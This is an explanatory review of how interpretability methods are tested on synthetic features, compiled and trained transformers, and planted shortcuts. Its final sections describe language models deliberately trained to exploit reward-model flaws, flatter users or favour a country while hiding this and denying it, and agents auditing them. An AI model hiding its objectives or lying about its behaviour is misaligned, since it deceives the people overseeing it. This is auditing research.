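Some measures of recovery compare directions. In the simplest, researchers find the dictionary vector with the highest cosine similarity to each planted feature and count the feature as recovered if the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.8. One dictionary vector can be the best match for several features, so researchers also use the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC). They pair each dictionary vector with a different feature, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. The MCC is the average similarity across these pairs, ignoring sign.

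Other measures compare activity. The F1 score, used earlier for clusters of points, is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,P(\text{feature and latent active})}{P(\text{feature active}) + P(\text{latent active})}$$

A small example shows why researchers need these measures as well as the reconstruction error. The true features are the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the autoencoder has learned the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. If latents can be negative, the learned pair reconstructs any input $(f_1, f_2)$ exactly:

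$$(f_1, f_2) = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt 2} + \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{(1, -1)}{\sqrt 2}$$

The explained variance is 100%, but each learned direction has a similarity of only 0.71 to its matched feature, so neither feature passes the 0.8 threshold. If each feature is active independently on 10% of inputs, both latents are non-zero on the 19% where at least one feature is active. The F1 score is therefore 2 × 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.19), or about 0.69.

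In this example, both pairs give zero reconstruction error, so only two common assumptions favour the true pair: that latents are non-negative and that they are sparse. Reconstructing (0, 1) with the rotated pair requires a negative latent, which a ReLU encoder can't produce. The rotated pair also needs two active latents for a single feature, with an L1 norm of 1.41 instead of 1.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

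Earlier synthetic tests of sparse autoencoders typically planted about twice as many features as dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues ran a harder test. They planted 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per input. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so wrong size or sparsity settings couldn't explain a failure.

In the first version of the data, all features were equally frequent. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders also recovered almost none. These three designs still explained about 67% of the variance, which researchers would usually consider reasonably good.

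Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on every input, which leaves training less room to find other solutions. TopK assumes that every input has exactly 20 active features, which was rarely true in these data because the number varied with a standard deviation of about 4.5. BatchTopK assumes only an average of 20, which was correct, but this was not enough for training to find the features.

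The data contained enough information to recover the planted features. In 100 dimensions, 100 random directions are almost certainly linearly independent, so by the earlier uniqueness condition, only one set of at most 50 active features can produce a given input exactly. TopK's result shows that training can find the directions. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) similarly describes its own negative result on synthetic data as a gap between what is recoverable in principle and what is recoverable in practice.

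The encoder may be part of the problem. Suppose all active features have strength 1, and the encoder scores each feature by the dot product of the input with the feature's true direction. An active feature scores about 1, but overlap with the other active features adds noise to each score, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Of the 3,180 or so inactive features, about 40 will score above 1 by chance, twice the number of active features. Training can produce better weights, but Nelson and colleagues note that calculating sparse latents in a single step is difficult even when the dictionary is known. If an encoder can't select the right latents, a dictionary of blended directions may reconstruct the data better than the true one.

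In the second version of the data, the features' frequencies had a long tail, from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. TopK now recovered 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so comparing explained variance would not show that TopK had recovered about five times as many true features as the others.

The autoencoders recovered almost only the most frequent features. With these frequencies, the most common 7% of features account for half of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%, so the low percentages exaggerate how much of a typical input the dictionaries failed to describe. It is also unsurprising that they missed features that appear three times in a million inputs. Neither point applies to the first version, where every feature was equally common.

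### A benchmark with hierarchy and correlation

The planted features in that test were independent, which features in language are not. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, created a standard dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions that includes dependencies between them. For each input, their program works as follows:

1. It draws one Gaussian number per feature, with weak correlations between the numbers. A feature is active if its number exceeds a threshold, which is 1.28 for a feature with a probability of 10%.
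2. It switches off features whose parent is inactive. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever".
3. It keeps at most one child of each parent, since an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.
4. It multiplies a child's strength by its parent's relative strength and adds up the active directions.

The second step makes children rarer than intended, so the program draws them more often to compensate. A child that should appear in 5% of inputs, with a parent that appears in 25%, starts with a probability of 20%. The program also corrects for the third step. The most common feature is active on 40% of inputs and the rarest on one in 2,000. On average, 34 features are active at once.

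A feature's similarity to its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. A random direction would also have a best match of about 0.15, so this value is a baseline for the MCC.

Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* recommends training autoencoders with only 4,096 latents, on the grounds that a language model probably has more features than any dictionary has latents. The table shows results from the *SynthSAEBench* page. About 25 of the 4,096 most common features are active on an average input.

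| Design | Explained variance, L0 = 25 | MCC, L0 = 25 | F1, L0 = 25 | F1, L0 = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | 0.835 | 0.693 | 0.446 | 0.444 |
| JumpReLU | 0.795 | 0.753 | 0.732 | 0.824 |
| BatchTopK | 0.792 | 0.757 | 0.732 | 0.818 |
| Matryoshka | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.879 | 0.860 |
| Standard L1 | 0.765 | 0.604 | 0.556 | 0.578 |

The L1 autoencoder scores poorly on explained variance and MCC. Among the other four, the better a design reconstructs the data, the worse its directions match the planted features. Differences between training runs are far too small to explain this pattern. JumpReLU and BatchTopK also have higher F1 scores with 20 active latents than with 25, although 25 is about the correct number. Decode Research attributes this to absorption.

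A supervised linear probe trained with the true labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information is available to a linear method. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the problem lies in the autoencoders and their training, because the data satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction.

Some of the shortfall comes from the size of the dictionary. There are four times as many features as latents, so latents that mix features can lower the reconstruction error, which is the hedging described earlier. In the blog post *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin estimates the size of this effect by training a dictionary of 4,096 vectors with the features' true activity in place of an encoder. Its MCC was about 0.87, so even perfect latent values would not have produced a perfect dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso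 don't see this as a flaw in the benchmark, because an autoencoder for a language model also has fewer latents than there are features.

The benchmark reproduces several findings from language models:

- Matryoshka autoencoders have better latents than their reconstruction suggests, and matching pursuit has worse ones.
- Supervised probes detect concepts better than latents do.
- A higher L0 makes latents respond to more of a feature's occurrences, but also to more inputs without the feature.
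- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well.

This agreement suggests that the synthetic data have something in common with real activations. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included hierarchy and correlation because earlier work had shown that both cause trouble for autoencoders, so some of the agreement was expected. More convincingly, Matryoshka autoencoders generally kept their lead in MCC and F1 when the researchers varied the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the hierarchy. But when they made the features' strengths vary widely, the L1 autoencoder had the best MCC, and they don't know why.

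### How matching pursuit fits the overlap

Matching pursuit selects latents one at a time. It finds the dictionary vector most similar to the input, subtracts that vector's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. After 25 rounds, it adds up the contributions. It is more flexible than the usual encoder, which calculates all the scores in a single step.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this flexibility by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping 16,384 features. Features overlap more in fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, matching pursuit explained more of the variance while every other design explained less, but matching pursuit's MCC and F1 fell.

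Chance matches can explain this. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 4,096 random directions has a similarity of about 0.14 to any given vector, so subtracting the vector's component in that direction removes about 2% of its squared length. In 256 dimensions, the similarity is about 0.24 and the reduction is between 5% and 6%. These reductions occur even if the vector is pure noise. Matching pursuit can repeat the search on each remainder, so it can keep reducing the error with latents whose features aren't present.

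Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this may be why the simple encoder of a standard autoencoder is hard to beat. The encoder's limited form prevents it from finding some concepts but may also stop it from fitting accidental overlaps.

### Which metrics agree with the planted features?

The planted features can also be used to test the metrics that researchers apply to language models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six metrics from SAEBench, including two variants of sparse probing. Auto-interpretability and an editing test called RAVEL need real text or a real language model, but Chanin built synthetic versions of three kinds of test:

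- *Sparse probing* trains a classifier for a concept using only a few latents.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) trains probes for four related classes, such as professions. It switches off the latents that matter most to one probe and checks whether that probe suffers more than the others.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, for instance with only male doctors and female non-doctors. It then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

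In the synthetic versions, planted features replace professions and gender. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders, using the five designs in the table at seven levels of L0, and ranked them by each metric and by MCC. The next table gives the correlation between each metric's ranking and the MCC ranking, which is 1 if they match and −1 if one reverses the other. Features outside the most common 4,096 serve as a control, because a dictionary of this size isn't expected to contain them. They were too rare for the SCR test.

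| Metric | Latents used or switched off | Correlation with MCC, common features | Correlation with MCC, rare features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | – |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | – |

Sparse probing does fairly well, but with 16 latents nearly every autoencoder scored above 99% on single common features, which makes good dictionaries hard to tell apart. TPP has no correlation with MCC at its standard setting of 10 latents, and a higher correlation for features the dictionary isn't expected to contain. SCR looks acceptable at 10 latents but gives higher scores to worse dictionaries at 500.

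Chanin also scored an oracle, an artificial autoencoder with the true directions and exactly the right activity. At the standard setting, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders, possibly because it represents each feature with a single latent, so switching off ten latents removes the unwanted feature along with several others that the probe could have used.

TPP and SCR also behaved oddly on Gemma-2-2B. When Chanin switched off 500 latents, both scores fell as training progressed, as if the autoencoders got worse with training. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the two metrics. Their problems also weaken one of the parallels between the synthetic benchmark and language models, because *SAEBench* relied partly on them when it found that Matryoshka autoencoders separated concepts much better than other designs.

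Three other controls had deliberate faults. Two had random weights, and the third was a trained autoencoder whose dictionary vectors Chanin shuffled, so each latent activated at the right times but pointed in another latent's direction. Chanin also applied the shuffled control and one of the random ones to Gemma-2-2B.

| Autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B | Sparse probing | Auto-interpretability | RAVEL | TPP | SCR |
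|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.046 | 0.208 |
| Shuffled dictionary | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | 0.004 | −0.002 |
| Random weights, same L0 | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | 0.002 | −0.002 |

Sparse probing and auto-interpretability did not detect the shuffling at all, because they use only the latents' activity. Sparse probing still correlated with MCC, which measures directions, among the 35 trained autoencoders. This can happen because training tends to improve a latent's activity and its direction together. Despite the correlation, sparse probing cannot detect a fault that affects only the direction. The two rejected metrics did detect the shuffled dictionary, so a researcher who drops them still needs an intervention such as RAVEL to check the directions.

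### Data that share the method's assumptions

Synthetic activation vectors are weighted sums of a few fixed directions, which is the form a sparse autoencoder assumes. The data therefore satisfy the autoencoder's assumptions by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a "controlled lower-bound test". A design that fails when its assumptions are true is unlikely to work on a real network, and the failure can't be blamed on nonlinear features. Success shows that the design works if networks represent features this way, but it isn't evidence that they do.

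Chanin's experiment with automated research shows that a high benchmark score may mean little for real networks. Chanin asked Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to improve the benchmark scores and let it run experiments in a loop with occasional suggestions. According to *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, the best F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the supervised probes, and the MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Among other ideas, Claude adapted an algorithm from a 2010 paper to correct the latents over several steps. Using more than three steps raised the explained variance but made the latents track the true features less well, much as matching pursuit had.

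Chanin could not show that these changes help on language models. The multi-step encoder seemed to break on those models at the setting that had worked on synthetic data, and the metrics were too noisy to give a clear result at gentler settings. Chanin suspects that Claude fitted the design too closely to one synthetic dataset, and planned to use a collection of datasets with different properties. This would make the designs less dependent on one set of frequencies or correlations, but the features would still be linear.

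Failures should also be interpreted cautiously, since synthetic data can be harder than real activations. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, a feature's similarity to its closest neighbour was roughly 0.35, more than twice the value in SynthSAEBench. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they depend on each other, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not set these numbers from measurements.

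### Data that break the assumptions

Running a sparse autoencoder on data without sparse linear features can show what it outputs when its assumptions are false. Shi and colleagues point out that it still returns a reconstruction, so the output alone doesn't show that the assumptions are false.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers data in which some features, such as a circle, occupy several dimensions. An autoencoder may keep adding latents to the circle and leave out rare features. The earlier formula for the colour circle shows how this could happen. If one latent is active at a time, going from 12 to 13 latents lowers the average squared error on the circle from 0.0225 to 0.0192. If the circle appears in 10% of inputs, the extra latent reduces the overall error by about 0.00033. A latent for a separate linear feature of strength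 1 would reduce it by less if that feature appeared in fewer than one input in 3,000, so the autoencoder would use the latent for the circle instead.

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) tested a TopK autoencoder on points from three four-dimensional flat subspaces of a 40-dimensional space. The autoencoder had four active latents for each point, which matched the dimension of each subspace. But it used different sets of latents for different points in the same subspace, so counting the latents used across a subspace gave the wrong dimension. Bhalla and colleagues found similar problems for circles and spheres in their work on curved concepts.

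Such data also need other measures of success, because MCC and F1 require a correct latent for each feature and no single latent is the correct match for a circle. A researcher could instead check whether a fixed group of latents spans the circle's plane. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add such data to their benchmark, but say that evaluation is difficult. They also suggest generating data under several hypotheses about how networks represent features, and seeing which data make autoencoders train as they do on language models. The benchmark would then test these hypotheses, although different structures could produce the same training behaviour.

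Synthetic data are most useful when they lead to a prediction that researchers can check in real networks. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied why some dictionaries contain many dead latents, which are never active. They suspected a large constant offset in the activation vectors. If $\mu$ is the average activation vector and $w$ is a latent's encoder direction, the latent's score before training is

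$$w \cdot h = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (h - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every input. If it is negative and large enough, no input can activate the latent. Simon and colleagues define $\gamma$ as the length of $\mu$ divided by the overall size of the variation around it. For random encoder directions and 100,000 inputs, they calculate that the share of latents with permanently negative scores is about

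$$\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Almost no latents are dead in this way at $\gamma = 1$. At $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for the protein model AlphaFold3, about 39% are. More latents die under TopK because their scores are positive but never among the largest.

Results on synthetic data with a controlled offset closely matched the formula. Simon and colleagues then measured $\gamma$ in 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, and found a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of permanently negative latents. They also subtracted the average activation vector before training, which reduced the total share of dead latents at the start of training from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3.

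## Do methods find a mechanism planted in a whole network?

Artificial activation vectors show whether a method recovers features, but no network computes anything with them. To test explanations of a computation, researchers need a complete system whose workings they already know. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) used the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from single transistors to the circuits that fetch, decode and carry out instructions. Jonas and Kording simulated its 3,510 transistors while it started up three video games, and analysed the recordings with standard neuroscience methods.

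In one analysis, Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only some of them. Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two bits, and knowing which games need that circuit at start-up reveals little about what it does. A researcher might wrongly conclude from these results that the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor".

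Other methods gave similar results. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of the five transistors shown as examples was directly related to that brightness. Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity, found some real connections, but it missed an obvious one in one game and linked two independent parts of the instruction decoder in another. A method that summarises all the activity in six components recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, which are real signals but don't explain how the chip processes information.

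Most of these findings were true. The methods looked for parts whose activity matched a game or an external variable, and found them. Jonas and Kording note that the removal experiment would have been more informative with a task that isolated a single operation. They also warn against generalising from a processor to a brain. They judged the results against an engineer's understanding of the chip, not a numerical score.

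### Compiling a program into a transformer

Researchers can also build a neural network to a known design. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs use RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the two kinds of layer in a transformer. An operation on each token separately becomes an MLP layer, a small network that processes one position at a time. An operation that moves information between positions becomes an attention head, which gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions.

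One of their programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiled network represents each position by a vector with 14 entries. Twelve describe the input, and the other two are reserved for the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On the input "x a c x", the network works as follows:

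1. An MLP layer reads the token and writes 1 into the `is_x` entry at the first and fourth positions. The entry stays at 0 elsewhere.
2. An attention head compares positions. By default, Tracr gives the selected positions, here the current and earlier ones, a score 100 higher than the rest. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so later positions receive almost no weight and the selected ones share it equally.
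3. The head averages `is_x` with these weights and writes the result into the `frac_prevs` entry. At the third position, it averages 1, 0 and 0, which gives ⅓.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |

A researcher can run an interpretability method on this network and compare the method's explanation with the program. For example, a probe should find `is_x` after the MLP layer, and a circuit-discovery method should select that layer and the attention head. The network also has two layers that do nothing, which are there because the architecture requires attention and MLP layers to alternate.

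Compiled networks look very different from networks trained by gradient descent. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own directions throughout the network, perpendicular to those of every other variable, so there is no superposition. These directions also line up with single entries of the activation vector. A method that assumes one neuron per concept would therefore do well on a Tracr network even if it failed on a trained one. Lindner and colleagues point out that rotating the activations would remove this advantage. They recommend treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement, not full validation.

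Compressing the activations with a learned linear map made the networks more realistic. The network for counting "x" tokens still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed network for sorting numbers sorted almost perfectly but no longer followed its program exactly, and its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original ones. The program represented each number's target position with a separate entry for every possible position, while the compressed network seemed to use a single value.

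Writing RASP programs is slow, so for *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) asked GPT-4 to write them. It wrote correct programs for 49 of the 121 tasks, and they wrote the rest by hand. They checked each program and its compiled network on 1,000 inputs. Most of the programs are simple, with around six calls to RASP functions, but the longest has 43.

Thurnherr and Scheurer think the collection is suitable for testing methods but not for developing them, because a method tuned on such sparse weights might not work on trained networks. They argue that a method that can interpret trained networks should also be able to interpret compiled ones. Lindner and colleagues are less sure, since a method might rely on properties that only trained networks have. For example, a sparse autoencoder needs many features that are rarely active together, and a program with two variables has very few.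 Failure on a compiled network therefore counts against a method only if the network meets the method's basic requirements.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with ordinary random weights and uses gradient descent to train each network to follow a known circuit. It contains 86 small transformers, of which 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification.

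Gupta and colleagues turn the interchange interventions of causal abstraction into a training objective. They first assign each part of the program to an attention head or MLP layer. During training, they swap the state of an assigned component between two inputs and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's output after the corresponding swap. They also penalise the network if it fails the task when nothing is swapped.

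These two penalties are not enough, as a small example shows. Suppose the task is to compute $3x + 2$, and the researcher assigns the whole calculation to component A. The trained network could instead work like this:

$$A = x, \qquad B = 2A, \qquad \text{output} = A + B + 2$$

If the original input is 1 and the researcher swaps in A from an input of 5, then A is 5, B is 10 and the output is 17. This matches the program, so the network passes, although B causes most of the change in the output. Swapping B alone reveals the problem, because A stays at 1, B becomes 10, and the output is 13 instead of 5. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a *strictness* penalty, which applies when swapping an unassigned component changes the network's output.

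In the 16 main models, swapping any single component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of the outputs, and usually none. The weights also look more natural than Tracr's. For the program that counts "x" tokens, Gupta and colleagues compared the weights in one layer with those of an ordinarily trained network. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weight distributions was 0.16 for their network and 6.87 for the Tracr version.

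But the planted circuit fully describes the network only under the kind of intervention used in training. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping their states, some components outside the circuit mattered. In one model, the typical outside component changed 75% of the outputs. When they replaced all the outside components at once with their average activations, none of the outputs for the program that counts "x" tokens was within 0.05 of the original, although most were within 0.25. Such interventions can push a network into states that no input produces, so the circuits may still be right for normal inputs.

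Gupta and colleagues then tested five circuit-discovery methods. They scored each by the probability that it ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it. The table compares ACDC with the other four. The third column gives the chance that ACDC scores higher when each method is applied to a randomly chosen task, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Method | How it selects the circuit | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
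|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Removes connections one by one and keeps those that matter | – | – |
| Subnetwork probing, components | Learns which components to keep, with a sparsity penalty | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | Does the same for connections | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates every connection's effect from gradients | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| The same with integrated gradients | Uses a smoother estimate of the gradients | 0.56 | 0.10 |

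An earlier comparison found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good on a few tasks, including some where the standard was a circuit that people had worked out by hand. Such circuits are an uncertain standard, because Gupta and colleagues found that, in GPT-2 small, some components outside the published circuit for indirect object identification affected the output more than some inside it.

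However, the planted networks may favour ACDC. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every swap in the validation data. This would disadvantage methods that rely on gradients, although the version with integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC. The networks are also tiny, and each performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues did not evaluate sparse autoencoders on them because the networks contain so few features.

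### Planting a shortcut in the training data

Changing the training data is a simpler way to control what a network uses. Suppose a cancer clinic prints a timestamp on its X-rays. A network trained to detect cancer might use the timestamp, because patients at the clinic are more likely to have cancer. Researchers can add such a mark to a dataset and check whether explanations reveal it.

Adding the mark doesn't guarantee that the network will use it, because the network might still rely on the rest of the picture. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in an earlier test that paired dogs and birds with different backgrounds. A network could classify those pictures accurately from the animal alone, so an explanation that highlighted the animal was not necessarily wrong.

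Zhou and colleagues solve this by changing the labels too. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. They then add a mark that depends on the new label. A network that ignores the mark has an expected accuracy of at most

$$\max(r,\, 1 - r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, the original picture contains no information about the label. The probability that a network ignoring the mark would get 190 of 200 test pictures right is about $10^{-44}$, so a network that does this well must be using the mark.

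They trained 100 image networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species by marks added to the pictures: watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes in brightness or colour. In the 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, a correct explanation should place nearly all the importance on the altered region. None of the five explanation methods did so consistently. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did best, placing an average of 69% of the importance there, but the region covered 40% of the picture. SHAP worked best on watermarks, where the importance it assigned to the mark rose as the network became more accurate during training.

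Explanations of text had similar problems. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. A network reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using these articles. Researchers sometimes treat a network's attention weights as an explanation, but the articles received only 8.6% of the attention weights, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text. Models that select a few words before classifying a review usually found the articles. But when only the articles in one half of the review carried information, these models sometimes selected useless articles from the other half.

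Random labels make the correct answer certain, but real shortcuts usually accompany genuine evidence. When Zhou and colleagues kept more of the original labels, they could only calculate a range for the mark's correct share of the importance. For a perfect classifier, the mark's Shapley value is at least $1.5 - r$ of the total, so at $r = 0.8$ any share from 70% to 100% could be correct.

### Useful marks and conspicuous marks

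A method can pass a test with a watermark just because watermarks are conspicuous. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) checked for this by training three groups of networks to distinguish cats from dogs. The first group was trained on photographs in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. For the second group, the same watermark was on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so it carried no information about the animal. The third group was trained on photographs without the watermark.

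The networks in the first group did use the watermark. On similar test data, the probability that they ranked a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph was 0.92. It fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The other networks showed no comparable drop.

The explanations hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues measured how much importance five methods assigned to the watermarked area. Whether a test picture contained the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in that importance, but whether it had been informative during training explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, as Adebayo and colleagues had found when they randomised networks in 2018.

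A map that highlights an uninformative watermark can be correct. The networks that had never seen the watermark did slightly worse when it appeared on half of the test pictures, so it affected some of their outputs. But a researcher can't tell from these maps whether a network has learned a shortcut.

### When the user doesn't know what to look for

In many tests, the researcher already knows where the mark is, but in practice people often use explanations to find shortcuts that nobody suspected. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal such shortcuts, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class.

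To check whether a network used the signal, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network spurious if it reassigned more than 85% of these pictures to the signal's class, and normal if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every signal and class. They then compared saliency maps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows the results for the hospital tag in hand X-rays.

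| Comparison | Good result | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network's map of a tagged picture, with a map of the tag alone | High | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged picture, with a map of the tag alone | Low | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Maps from the spurious and normal networks, for an untagged picture | Low | 0.37 | 0.75 |

Both methods seem able to confirm a suspected tag (top row), but they also highlight the tag when the network doesn't use it (middle row). The bottom row shows what a user would see if they didn't know about the tag and looked only at ordinary pictures. Guided backpropagation produces similar maps for the two networks, so the user has little reason for concern. None of the methods reliably revealed that a network used the blurred background, even when the researcher knew about it.

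The gradient maps are harder to interpret. A similarity of 0.37 means that the two networks' maps differed, but the difference doesn't reveal what is wrong with the spurious network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, suggests that some explanations may help to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing how well types of explanation do this. Even if such a score separates the two networks, a user who has only one of them may not notice anything unusual.

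Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The table gives the median ratings. A concept-based explanation shows how strongly a prediction depends on concepts the researcher has chosen. Influential examples are the training pictures that most affected a prediction.

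| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept-based | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When participants weren't warned about possible shortcuts, the saliency maps and concept-based explanations lowered their rating of the spurious network by a point, but not enough for them to reject it. Only participants who received both a warning and concept-based explanations rejected the network. Concept-based explanations test concepts that someone has already named, so they depend on the user suspecting the right shortcut.

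### Language models with hidden behaviours

Marks and colleagues (2025) planted a more complex mechanism. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the reward models that developers use to train chatbots, and to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. One model and four teams are too few to show which tools explain the three teams' success.

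In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. One version learned only from examples of suitable denials, while the other also learned to avoid confessions, which made it more secretive.

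Sheshadri and colleagues used an investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions a model, uses one additional tool and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right. They ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Letting the model continue a plain text | 34.5–35.0 |
| The same, with another language model writing many prompts | 58.0 |
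| Letting the model write the user's next message, with many prompts | 53.2 |
| Choosing the start of the model's answer, with many prompts | 51.6 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

Tools that examine the model's activations did worse than the best prompting tools. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit for any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes ignored a tool, failed to separate evidence from noise, or didn't form a hypothesis from the evidence. The scores therefore measure the tool and the agent together, and a tool can score low even when it reveals useful evidence of the behaviour.

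The success rates also need a baseline, because an agent with ten guesses might name a common problem such as flattery without learning anything from the model. Guesses from an agent with no access to the model would provide that baseline. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in an ordinary model.

### Does narrow training leave a trail?

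*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) raises the concern that planted behaviours may be easier to find than behaviours that arise during normal training. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the paper found that simple interpretability techniques can recover information about the fine-tuning data of some models trained on synthetic documents.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose training on a single topic shifts the activation vector by the same amount $\delta$ on every input, plus a change $\varepsilon(x)$ that varies from text to text and averages zero. A researcher who has the model from before and after training can average the difference over $n$ unrelated texts:

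$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_{\text{after}}(x_i) - h_{\text{before}}(x_i)\big) = \delta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon(x_i)$$

If the texts are independent, the last term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 texts, the noise is a tenth as large as with one, and $\delta$ may point towards words from the training topic. The researcher would have found a trace of the training data without needing to trigger the behaviour or understand how the model produces it.

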